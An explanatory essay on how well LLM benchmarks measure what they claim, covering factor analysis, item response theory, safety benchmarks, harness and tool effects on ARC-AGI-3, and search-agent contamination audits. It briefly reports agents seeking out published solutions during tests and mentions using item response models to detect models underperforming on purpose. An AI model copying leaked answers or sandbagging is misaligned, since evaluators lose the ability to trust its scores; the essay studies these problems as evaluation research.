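Developers can make a language model better at almost everything by making it larger, which has no close parallel in human testing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Ryan Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. A 2023 study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues had shown signs of this. It found three factors, and the largest correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

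Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 of the BBH tasks, which include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of items as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average fell to 0.48. When he fitted an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

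His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, puts size into the equations. Size affects a few abilities, and the abilities affect the scores:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the number of parameters, w gives the effect of size on each ability, and the error allows two models of the same size to differ. B′ is the transformed scores. Accuracy on a multiple-choice task starts near the guessing rate, climbs as models grow and levels off towards 100%, and the transformation turns this S-shaped curve into a straight line. Three sizeable factors then replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns associates the first with counting and simple parsing, the second with sarcasm and common sense, and the third with tracking a situation over many steps, which appears mostly in the largest models.

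He concludes that adding size to the model shows the general factor to be "illusory", but his own results indicate that the dominant factor split because he transformed the scores to straighten the curve. When he fitted the transformed scores without size, the three main factors already had 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size changed almost nothing.

A factor's correlation with model size also doesn't show that the factor is merely a proxy for size. Scores on a vocabulary test rise with children's age, but the test still measures vocabulary. Extra parameters may make a language model more capable in general, and the structured model assumes that size affects scores through abilities.

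In the best test in the thesis, Kearns set aside each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how scores on that task related to those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. He compared his predictions with those from model size alone and from *principal components*, a technique that has no error term and so treats the quirks of each benchmark as part of the ability.

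| Method | Average squared error on held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat size alone on all 19 tasks. This counts against the strong version of his claim, because if the tasks had only size in common, the other 18 scores should have added very little. The structured model's lead over principal components is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, which could easily happen with two equally good methods, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, Temporal sequences, accounted for about 70% of the gap between the two methods' averages.

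So model size explains part of the agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remains unexplained. The thesis doesn't settle whether the rest comes from general ability or another shared cause, such as the amount and quality of training data, which parameter count doesn't capture.

### The difficulty of single items

A factor model of whole benchmarks can't tell which questions are responsible for a pattern. *Item response theory* works with single items. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

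P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ, and the item's difficulty on the same scale is b. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's *discrimination*, a, is how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

If an item has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 1.5 has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, of answering correctly, and a model with ability −0.5 has a probability of 12%. If the discrimination were only 0.2, the probabilities would be 55% and 45%, and the item would hardly distinguish the two models. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability to account for guessing. With four options, this minimum is 25%, and the weaker model's probability rises from 12% to 34%.

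Testers estimate all these numbers together from a large table of right and wrong answers. They can then compare models that took different questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that testers often save money by running only part of a benchmark, and that the average score then depends on how hard that part is. A model that gets 60% of a hard selection right may be better than one that gets 70% of an easy selection right, and an estimate of θ accounts for this difference in difficulty.

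Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford have done much to promote the approach. Their online textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (2026), argues that a system's average accuracy shows little about why it succeeds or which tasks it can't do. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which they wrote with two co-authors, uses item response theory to predict how performance grows with scale.

However, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. A school examination may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, while an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and a hundred models, many of them closely related. The estimates for any one question can then be unreliable.

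### Safety benchmarks that track reasoning

The formula above gives each model a single ability. If an item draws on two abilities, θ blends them. The multidimensional version gives the item a separate discrimination for each one:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here d sets how easy the item is overall. In September 2026, the American research institute Ai2 published *BenchMIRT*, which applies this kind of model to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to Ai2's safety suite. The analysis did not use this grouping, but it found two main dimensions that matched the two groups, and repeated runs gave the same result.

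Most benchmarks aligned with the categories their makers would expect, but the items in BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, aligned much more with reasoning than with safety. One item, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, is meant to detect age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who did what and answer from the evidence in the text. A model that loses track gets a low score for bias even if it has no prejudice about old people and phones. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues also grouped BBQ with reasoning tasks, using different models and a different method, which makes the finding more credible.

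BBQ may still partly measure bias. Ai2 claims only that a low score may partly reflect trouble with understanding or reasoning. Developers who train models to reason well may also take more care to remove stereotypes, which would make reasoning ability and BBQ scores correlate regardless of how difficult the text is. Examining the wrong answers would help to separate these explanations. A model that misreads the text should err against the stereotype about as often as in favour of it, while a biased model should mostly err in favour.

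WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems. Ai2's suite counts either a refusal or a failure to supply that knowledge as safe, so stronger reasoners got lower scores. A model that knows no chemistry looks very safe on this test even if it was never taught to refuse anything. The score may be a reasonable measure of how much harm a model could do, but it is a poor measure of how well the model behaves.

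Other benchmarks turned out to be mixtures. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, which aligned with safety, and harmless requests that test for excessive caution, which aligned more with reasoning. In HarmBench, requests for phishing emails aligned with safety, but requests for copyrighted song lyrics aligned with it much less. The average score on such a benchmark can stay the same while one part improves and the other gets worse.

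The two dimensions may depend on which benchmarks Ai2 chose. It chose some for reasoning and others for safety, so it isn't surprising that the main division in the answers was between those two groups. If the collection had included ten translation tests, a third dimension might well have appeared. The analysis is more informative about where each benchmark falls within this collection than about how many abilities language models have.

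In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They report that these benchmarks, too, duplicate one another and correlate heavily. They also use the fitted models to check for changes in behaviour, since a language model that suddenly fails items well below its estimated ability may be underperforming on purpose.

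### Does MMLU test facts or reasoning?

The most ambitious claim from an item-level analysis is that the total score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, primarily reflects how well a model retrieves facts rather than how well it reasons. Paquin and Jain (2026) say they demonstrate this in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*. They fitted the two-parameter formula to the answers of 1,000 open models, then looked for features that would explain why some questions are harder than others.

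Following its designers' categories, they divided MMLU into 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 in everything else. Their working assumption was that STEM questions generally require more reasoning and the rest more recall. The division is rough, as they acknowledge, because college biology counts as STEM and formal logic doesn't.

The two parts do not seem to test very different abilities, because models that are good at one are usually good at the other. The estimated correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability was 0.965, so the two abilities share 93% of their variation across models. Paquin and Jain emphasise that the correlation is reliably below 1, and that a statistical model with two abilities predicts hidden answers better than a model with one, but the improvement is very small. They report a gain of 243.6 units of log-likelihood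 over 703,696 answers, so adding the second ability raised the predicted probability of each actual answer by a factor of about 1.0003 on average.

The second part of the argument rests on nine features that a program extracts from the text of each question. Together they explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. The figure is low partly because difficulty is hard to predict from the text by any method. A neural network that read each question along with its options explained only about 13%, and knowing the subject alone explained about as much. Still, the nine features do not explain what makes most MMLU questions hard.

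Two of the nine features are meant to capture reasoning and two factual recall. The table gives each feature's effect on difficulty, with the other features held constant. An effect of 0.1 means questions one standard deviation higher on the feature are 0.1 standard deviations harder.

| Feature of the question | Meant to capture | Effect in STEM | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest chain of logical steps | Reasoning | 0.073 | 0.115 |
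| Number of logical steps | Reasoning | 0.088 | −0.010 |
| Rarity of the words | Recall | 0.047 | −0.010 |
| Share of names (people, places and so on) | Recall | 0.140 | 0.001 |

These results don't fit the headline claim. If the non-STEM questions mainly test recall, rare words and obscure names should make them harder, but both effects are practically zero. The longest chain of logical steps has the largest effect of the nine features on the non-STEM questions, and its raw effect is nearly the same on the STEM questions.

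Paquin and Jain rely instead on the differences between the two columns. When they treated all questions as independent, five of the nine differences were significant. But questions within a subject share sources, topics and formats, so the effective sample is closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 questions. After they allowed for this and for the number of comparisons, only the difference for names remained significant. A joint test of all nine was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.060).

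They suggest that names add constraints in STEM questions but help the model recall the answer in others. That may be right, but it changes the meaning of the feature, which they introduced as a measure of how much recall a question demands. Cronbach and Meehl would have asked for new data to test the new interpretation. The main reasoning feature also didn't track human ratings of difficulty on a separate set of mathematics problems once length was taken into account.

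The practical warning, that a firm choosing a model for engineering by total score could choose badly, is also weaker than it looks. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 22% were not among the 50 best at STEM. For random groups of 19 subjects, the same number as in STEM, the share was about the same, 22.4% on average.

Paquin and Jain report nearly all of these checks themselves, and they corrected one initially striking result. Questions with long chains of steps appeared to lower stronger models' scores much more than weaker models' (a correlation of −0.77). But simulated models with no such weakness showed a correlation of −0.90, because weak models already score close to chance and can't fall much further. When Paquin and Jain built the guessing floor into the equation, the effect was still there but small.

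The audit therefore shows only that MMLU's two parts are statistically distinguishable, that models rank almost identically on them, and that one feature of the text relates to difficulty differently in each. It doesn't establish that MMLU mainly measures recall. The 0.965 correlation doesn't refute that idea either, since recall and reasoning may improve together. Better evidence comes from an experiment that the audit cites only as background. MMLU-Pro reports that letting models write out their reasoning didn't improve scores on MMLU and sometimes lowered them, but considerably raised scores on its own test.

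### Rankings without scores

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret, but they may still be useful for ranking models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on this ground in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), though he is also critical of them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often does.

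Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition, where models kept their ranking when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test. He also cites a more extreme case, in which researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but differing from it in every other way they could manage. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. ImageNet's flaws therefore matter much less for deciding which of two designs is better than its critics suggest.

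Language models don't behave so neatly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, begin from the observation that benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are supposed to test similar skills. This can happen even with one strong factor. If two benchmarks each owe 75% of their variation to the same factor and share nothing else, they correlate at 0.75. With bell-shaped scores, the share of model pairs that they put in opposite orders is

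1/2 − arcsin(0.75)/π ≈ 0.23

The result of nearly a quarter of all comparisons would depend on which of the two benchmarks someone used, and the share would be higher for models close in ability.

Hardt's team thinks that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between rankings. In the ImageNet studies, every design was trained on the same images. Language models are trained on different data, and some have had far more practice at a given kind of task. The team therefore gave every model the same additional training for a benchmark before testing it, and the rankings became much more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect without any training data from the benchmark. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, both sets of mathematical word problems, differed at first but largely agreed after the models had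 practised on each task.

The adjusted ranking measures a model's potential, which should matter to a developer choosing a model for further training. Someone who will use the model as it comes needs to know how well it performs now, including any advantage from practice, so the original, contradictory rankings may be more relevant to them.

A stable ranking also doesn't show what the benchmark measures. WMDP could put the same hundred models in the same order every time, and a reader who took it as a ranking of good behaviour would still prefer the models that know least. If extra training makes *all* benchmarks agree, they no longer provide evidence for separate abilities such as reasoning or knowledge. The common order might reflect general ability or largely model size. Hardt's defence works best for the claim that one model is better than another overall, which is often all a researcher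 needs.

### Naming a factor and finding it inside a model

Researchers have to name each factor themselves, by looking at which benchmarks have high loadings on it and choosing a word that seems to fit. Kearns linked his second factor to "semantic intuition" because it was strongest on sarcasm, humorous names and judgements about causes, but someone else might have called it familiarity with popular culture.

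Even the number of "general" and "specific" factors is partly a matter of description. If M is a model's position on the mathematics factor in the invented table and K is its position on the knowledge factor, we can define two new factors, g = (M + K)/2 and s = (M − K)/2. Since M = g + s and K = g − s, the new pair predicts the same scores as the old one. Model B, with M = 1 and K = −1, has average general ability (g = 0) and a strong leaning towards mathematics (s = 1). One researcher can therefore report two separate abilities and another can report a general ability plus a leaning, and both descriptions will fit the scores in the table equally well.

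Statisticians call this freedom *rotation*, and it applies whenever there is more than one factor. For any matrix R that has an inverse,

Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f)

so the loadings and positions on the right fit as well as those on the left. Ai2 notes a simple instance in BenchMIRT, where separate runs can reverse the direction of an axis, and in one of them a *lower* value meant a safer model. Researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, which is sensible but brings their expectations into the result. *Validity*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, makes the broader point that observational data can't single out one network of relations around a construct. Researchers therefore have to assemble other kinds of evidence.

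A pattern across many models also does not establish an ability inside any one of them. Sha and Zhao report that scores on a mathematics benchmark and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. Neither correlation shows whether a particular model would get better or worse at MuSR if its developer improved its mathematics.

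A shared factor doesn't require a shared mechanism. If rich developers buy good mathematics and history data and poor developers can afford neither, mathematics and history scores will correlate strongly across models, even if the parts of each model that solve equations are separate from the parts that recall dates. The factor would reflect the developers' budgets. It would still help predict how the next model from a rich developer will score on a new test, which may be why such predictions succeed without anyone knowing what the factor is.

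Kearns accepts that his statistical model is purely observational and cannot support causal claims. To support one, researchers would have to change a single language model, for example by training it further on mathematics alone, and then rerun all ten benchmarks from the 2026 factor analysis. If only the mathematics scores rose, the training would have improved something narrower than the general factor. If the other scores also rose by roughly the amounts their loadings predict, the factor would look much more like an ability the language model has.

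## Experiments that add or remove tools and search

Retraining a language model to see what changes is expensive, but testers can easily change the scaffold, which is the software around the model. They can give the same model the same questions with and without a calculator, a search engine or a record of its earlier work. Since only the scaffold differs, it accounts for any difference in score beyond chance.

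### A calculator for word problems

The calculator that Cobbe and colleagues gave their models for GSM8K is the simplest case. Suppose model A chooses the right operations in 90% of problems and does each calculation correctly 98% of the time. On problems with four calculations, it scores 0.90 × 0.98⁴, or 83%. Model B chooses the right operations in 85% of problems but makes no arithmetic errors, so it scores 85%. If both models have a calculator, A leads by 90% to 85%.

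The ranking with the calculator is better if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning, and the ranking without it is better if the benchmark is meant to measure school mathematics, which includes arithmetic. Running the test both ways is more informative than either score alone, because the gap (7 points for A, none for B) shows how many points each model loses by doing its own arithmetic, assuming the calculator works and the model can use it.

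Giving a model a search engine makes it much harder to tell what a test measures than giving it a calculator does. A calculator only does arithmetic, while a search engine can supply a missing fact, a method, a worked solution to a similar problem or the answer itself.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without the web

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a research agent from Alibaba, on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent answered 23 correctly (15.4%) without web search and 37 (24.8%) with it. The model that Alibaba trained to make this agent answered 19 correctly. Search therefore added 14 correct answers and the extra training added four, though 149 questions are too few to measure either gain precisely.

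Wang and colleagues also cite a rise from 25.4% to 38.6% when xAI's Grok 4 had web access. They add that a stronger version, Grok 4 Heavy, reached 44.4%, "nearly doubling the original score". The second comparison changes both the system and its web access, so it can't isolate the effect of search.

Other models gained less. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, reports gains from tools of 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6, three Chinese models. Seed 2.0 had already scored 50.2% with no tools at all. These figures are *pass@4* scores, in which a question counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. If a model has the same chance p of getting each question right on every attempt, then

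pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

and a model that is right only 14% of the time gets a pass@4 of 45%. The gains are therefore not comparable with those for Tongyi or Grok.

A closed-book score on this exam reflects what a model knows and can work out, while a score with search reflects how well a system answers expert questions when it can look things up, as experts do. A hospital choosing an assistant for its doctors would care more about the score with search, provided search doesn't raise it by finding web pages that contain the exam's answers.

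### What a model may remember in ARC-AGI-3

Memory can matter as much as tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes it as a test of whether agents can explore, infer goals, build internal models of how an environment works, and plan. The metric compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

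ARC Prize's testing policy describes two *harnesses*, another word for scaffolds. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" uses features the model's developer built. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which summarises the record when it grows too long. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web.

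*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. The table gives percentages for this model and four others.

| Model | Standard harness | Private reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
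| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2 | 97.7 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are for the public games, whereas ARC Prize tests leading models on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness beside it, but lists Gemini's adapter score in the same column. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness. If the 97.7% is also an adapter score, Fable 5.2 trails by 2 points with the adapter, and which of the two best models ranks first depends on the harness.

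OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped settle open questions in mathematics, did very badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the score and cut the text the model produced to about a sixth. OpenAI turned on the settings one after the other but reports a score only for the two together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

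OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September found a similar gap. The model must also account for much of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, because the same two features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%. The news site The Next Web therefore went too far when it headlined the story *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Whether the standard harness underrates these models depends on whether good note-taking is part of the construct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Memory isn't on the list, although Faisal reports that the organisers included it when they summed up the year's results in December. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that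 a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to win under these conditions.

But the foundation also wants people and machines to take the same test, and the people who set the human baseline could remember what they were thinking on the previous move. The adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. The standard harness is still better for comparing developers' models under equal conditions, because a higher score with the adapter could come from better summarising software.

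### Are search agents searching?

A model can't know the rules of a new ARC-AGI-3 game in advance, but a search agent, which looks things up over many steps, may know the answer to a question before it starts searching. *LiveBrowseComp* examines this problem on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing. A typical question gives several obscure clues, such as the years in which a college held a three-day event and a graduation ceremony, and asks for the college's name.

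The researchers first tested six models on BrowseComp without any tools. The models' pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 44.5%, with MiniMax M2.5 scoring highest. Pass@4 counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct, so MiniMax M2.5's average accuracy could be as low as 11%. The correct answers can't have come from search. They also needn't have come from leaked questions, because a model may have learned the relevant facts from other text in its training data.

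With tools, MiniMax gained 28.5 points, rising from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 49.4, rising from 20.4% to 69.8%. Their final scores were close, although MiniMax could answer far more of the questions from memory. The difference in gains exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage at searching, because MiniMax had less room to improve. MiniMax gained 51% of the points it was missing without tools, and DeepSeek gained 62%.

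For the second experiment, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a selection of BrowseComp questions with its own library of documents. The library's makers had labelled the documents for each question as supporting the answer, irrelevant, or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The researchers removed every supporting document from the search index and left the rest, so the agents could search as usual but could never find support for the right answer. The table gives pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus.

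| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did much worse with this crippled search than with no search. To find out why, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, that information came from the model's own reasoning, rather than anything it had retrieved, in more than half of the queries, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a supporting document, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

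The researchers call this pattern *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. They argue that an agent guesses an answer from memory and searches mainly to confirm it, so a benchmark of old facts favors agents that already know what to look for.

They then built a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, on which memory should help little. It has 335 questions, and each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before they made it. The facts come from sources such as databases of films, earthquakes and software flaws, and the researchers filtered out widely reported events. One question in the paper leads to an eight-minute film from March 2026, partly through a clue about a production company named after a budgeting method. Checkers discarded a question if they could replace all of its recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

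Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. These scores are averages over four attempts (*avg@4*), so they aren't comparable with the pass@4 figures. The drops range from 14 to 36 points, a little less than the 25 to 40 in the abstract. People who tried both sets solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. As with GSM1k, the similar human results make it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder.

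### Distraction, caution and reliance on memory

The closed-book results are the most secure part of the study because they need little interpretation. The experiment with the stripped index is more doubtful because it removed evidence but kept the hard negatives. An agent that reads many pages about the wrong college may reject the right one, and *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that such documents can pull agents away from correct answers. Some of the drop may therefore show that agents are easily misled, which is a different weakness from relying on memory.

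The instructions differed too. In the closed-book test, the prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. With search, most models got a prompt that told them to cross-check sources, avoid "unsupported speculation" and answer once they had enough information. An agent that follows this prompt by declining to name a college when it finds no support gets no credit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two Kimi models used a different search prompt and scored lowest.

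The researchers think a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when search fails to support it. That would have raised scores in this experiment, but the agents had no way of knowing that someone had removed the useful documents from the library. If a good library contains nothing to support a guess, doubting the guess is often sensible. The low scores also don't fit well with the idea that agents simply trust memory over evidence, since such agents would have ignored the useless documents and kept their first answers. The scores fit better with the narrower claim that agents use search to check guesses and drop the ones they can't confirm.

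Two changes would separate the explanations. The researchers could remove the hard negatives as well, leaving only irrelevant documents, and use the same instruction about guessing in both conditions. If scores then stayed near 26%, distraction and caution would account for most of the fall. Counting wrong and missing answers separately would also help.

The origin of the queries is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also search by guessing. Someone who suspects that the college is in Nairobi will type "Nairobi" before seeing it on any page. The study has no comparable figure for human searchers. The number of search rounds supports the researchers' interpretation more directly. Agents finished a cluster of BrowseComp questions after very few rounds, as they would if they already suspected the answer, and this cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

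The rankings changed, but less than the paper suggests. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and concludes that the old rankings no longer predict performance reliably. Much of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last of the 11 models to sixth. The ranks of the other ten correlate at about 0.92.

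Differences in memory don't clearly explain which models fell furthest. MiniMax M2.5 had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 on BrowseComp-Plus, but its score with search fell slightly less on the new questions (32.4 points against 34.1). The new benchmark does show that scores on old questions greatly overstate how well agents find recent, obscure facts, but it less clearly shows which agents' scores depend most on memory.

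### Whether tools belong in the measurement

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it took the position that tools contaminate the measurement, according to the news site The Decoder. It wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% was therefore a very poor measure of the model's ability to learn new games.

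*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much engineering can achieve without a hand-made solution for each game. An open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, although the games and conditions differ. The agent tested hypotheses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices rather than any single component, so the score measures the whole system and can't show how good the model is by itself.

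OpenAI, by contrast, argues that benchmarks should test the system people use. It also argues that benchmarks rarely measure models in isolation, because every test involves choices about settings, harness and prompts. Using a harness that discards a model's reasoning is one of those choices, and a strange one if no product works that way. The Decoder agrees with the general point but notes that the official scores use one standard setup so that comparisons are fair.

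There is no neutral way to run a model, as OpenAI says, but some setups suit a given purpose better than others. If the stated construct is the knowledge stored in a model, the test has to be closed-book, because search would contaminate the score. Testing the ability to find unknown facts requires search, and answers recalled from memory contaminate the result, so BrowseComp is a poor test of that ability and LiveBrowseComp a better one. A firm that wants correct answers from a research assistant may not care whether the assistant remembered them or found them. BrowseComp's mixture of memory and search is then not a fault in itself, as long as the model's existing knowledge covers the firm's questions about as well as it covers BrowseComp's. If the firm mostly asks about last month's events, the lower scores on recent facts are the better guide.

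The construct in ARC-AGI-3 is harder to define because "agentic intelligence" could describe a model or a system. A harness written for one game plainly doesn't belong in a test of learning new games. A general ability to remember one's own reasoning seems to belong, since a player needs it to learn over many moves. Code tools are a less clear case. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write programs, and the model built its own maze solvers and planners for particular games. Building those tools was arguably part of the ability being tested. But the human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize interprets the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

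### Settings a report has to disclose

A report must at least name the tools, describe what the model could carry from one step to the next, and give the limits on text, steps and cost. LiveBrowseComp used one search service, allowed 250 steps and left out the summarising that many commercial agents rely on, which may have lowered the scores. The instructions also matter, as the two prompts about guessing show.

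The amount of reasoning that testers allow also affects scores, and its effect can depend on the harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. On the standard harness, the model did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at "low". Perhaps it then wrote more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps, but these are single runs and ARC Prize didn't test that explanation. Higher spending doesn't explain the adapter's higher score, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost about $26,000.

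Reports also have to explain how they combine several attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them against what happens. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. But the team used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise a score. In the version that reached 99%, Claude Opus 4.8 played first and a different model, Claude Fable 5, played the reruns, so that score reflects both models and the retry rule. The paper states the rule, so readers can take it into account.

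Even the model's name may not identify what ran. One of Frieder's selected ARC-AGI-3 submissions switched to a differently trained set of weights after six hours. To attribute a gain to the model or the scaffold, a tester has to hold the other fixed, ideally by running several models in several scaffolds and publishing the results for every combination. A reader who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official harness in July and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter in September would credit the new model with a rise of 92 points, but the rise on the standard harness was 55 points.

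## Audits of what search agents retrieve during tests

If a model has web search during a test, it may find the test's own questions and answers, and its score would then partly measure copying. A developer can disclose that the model had web search without knowing what it found. Auditors check for this problem by going through the logs of test runs to see which pages the agent retrieved.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named and defined *search-time contamination*, which occurs when a search during a test returns clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. For example, if a question asks about a rare enzyme, the test requires an agent to work out the answer from relevant sources, such as a paper on the enzyme. An agent that finds a copy of the test with its answer key hasn't done this, even if it gives the same answer.

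Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds leaked benchmark answers during the test, rather than learning them in training. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, points out that this can happen even if the benchmark was released after the model and so couldn't have been in its training data. Closed-book testing prevents leaks through search, but it doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers. Leaks through search are easier to audit than training contamination because the log lists the pages the agent retrieved, whereas developers rarely publish their training data.

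CAISI uses a broader term, *solution contamination*, for cases in which an agent solves a task with information that the test's makers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting the test imitates. The information may come from the web or from a file accidentally left in the test environment. CAISI found few successful cases of copying from the web in its own logs (four on a set of 40 hacking challenges and two among 498 coding tasks), though in some of them the model had sought out a published solution.

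Considering how an agent would be used in a realistic setting helps with borderline cases. PubMedQA is a benchmark of research questions drawn from articles in the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues ran 100 of its questions through Valyu, a research agent that can search PubMed, and counted leaks on most of them, though they report 78% in one part of their paper and 65 questions in another. A doctor with a research question wants an agent to find the article that answers it, so if Valyu found the original article, it is debatable whether this is contamination.

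### Copies on a data-sharing site

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A program flagged a question if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

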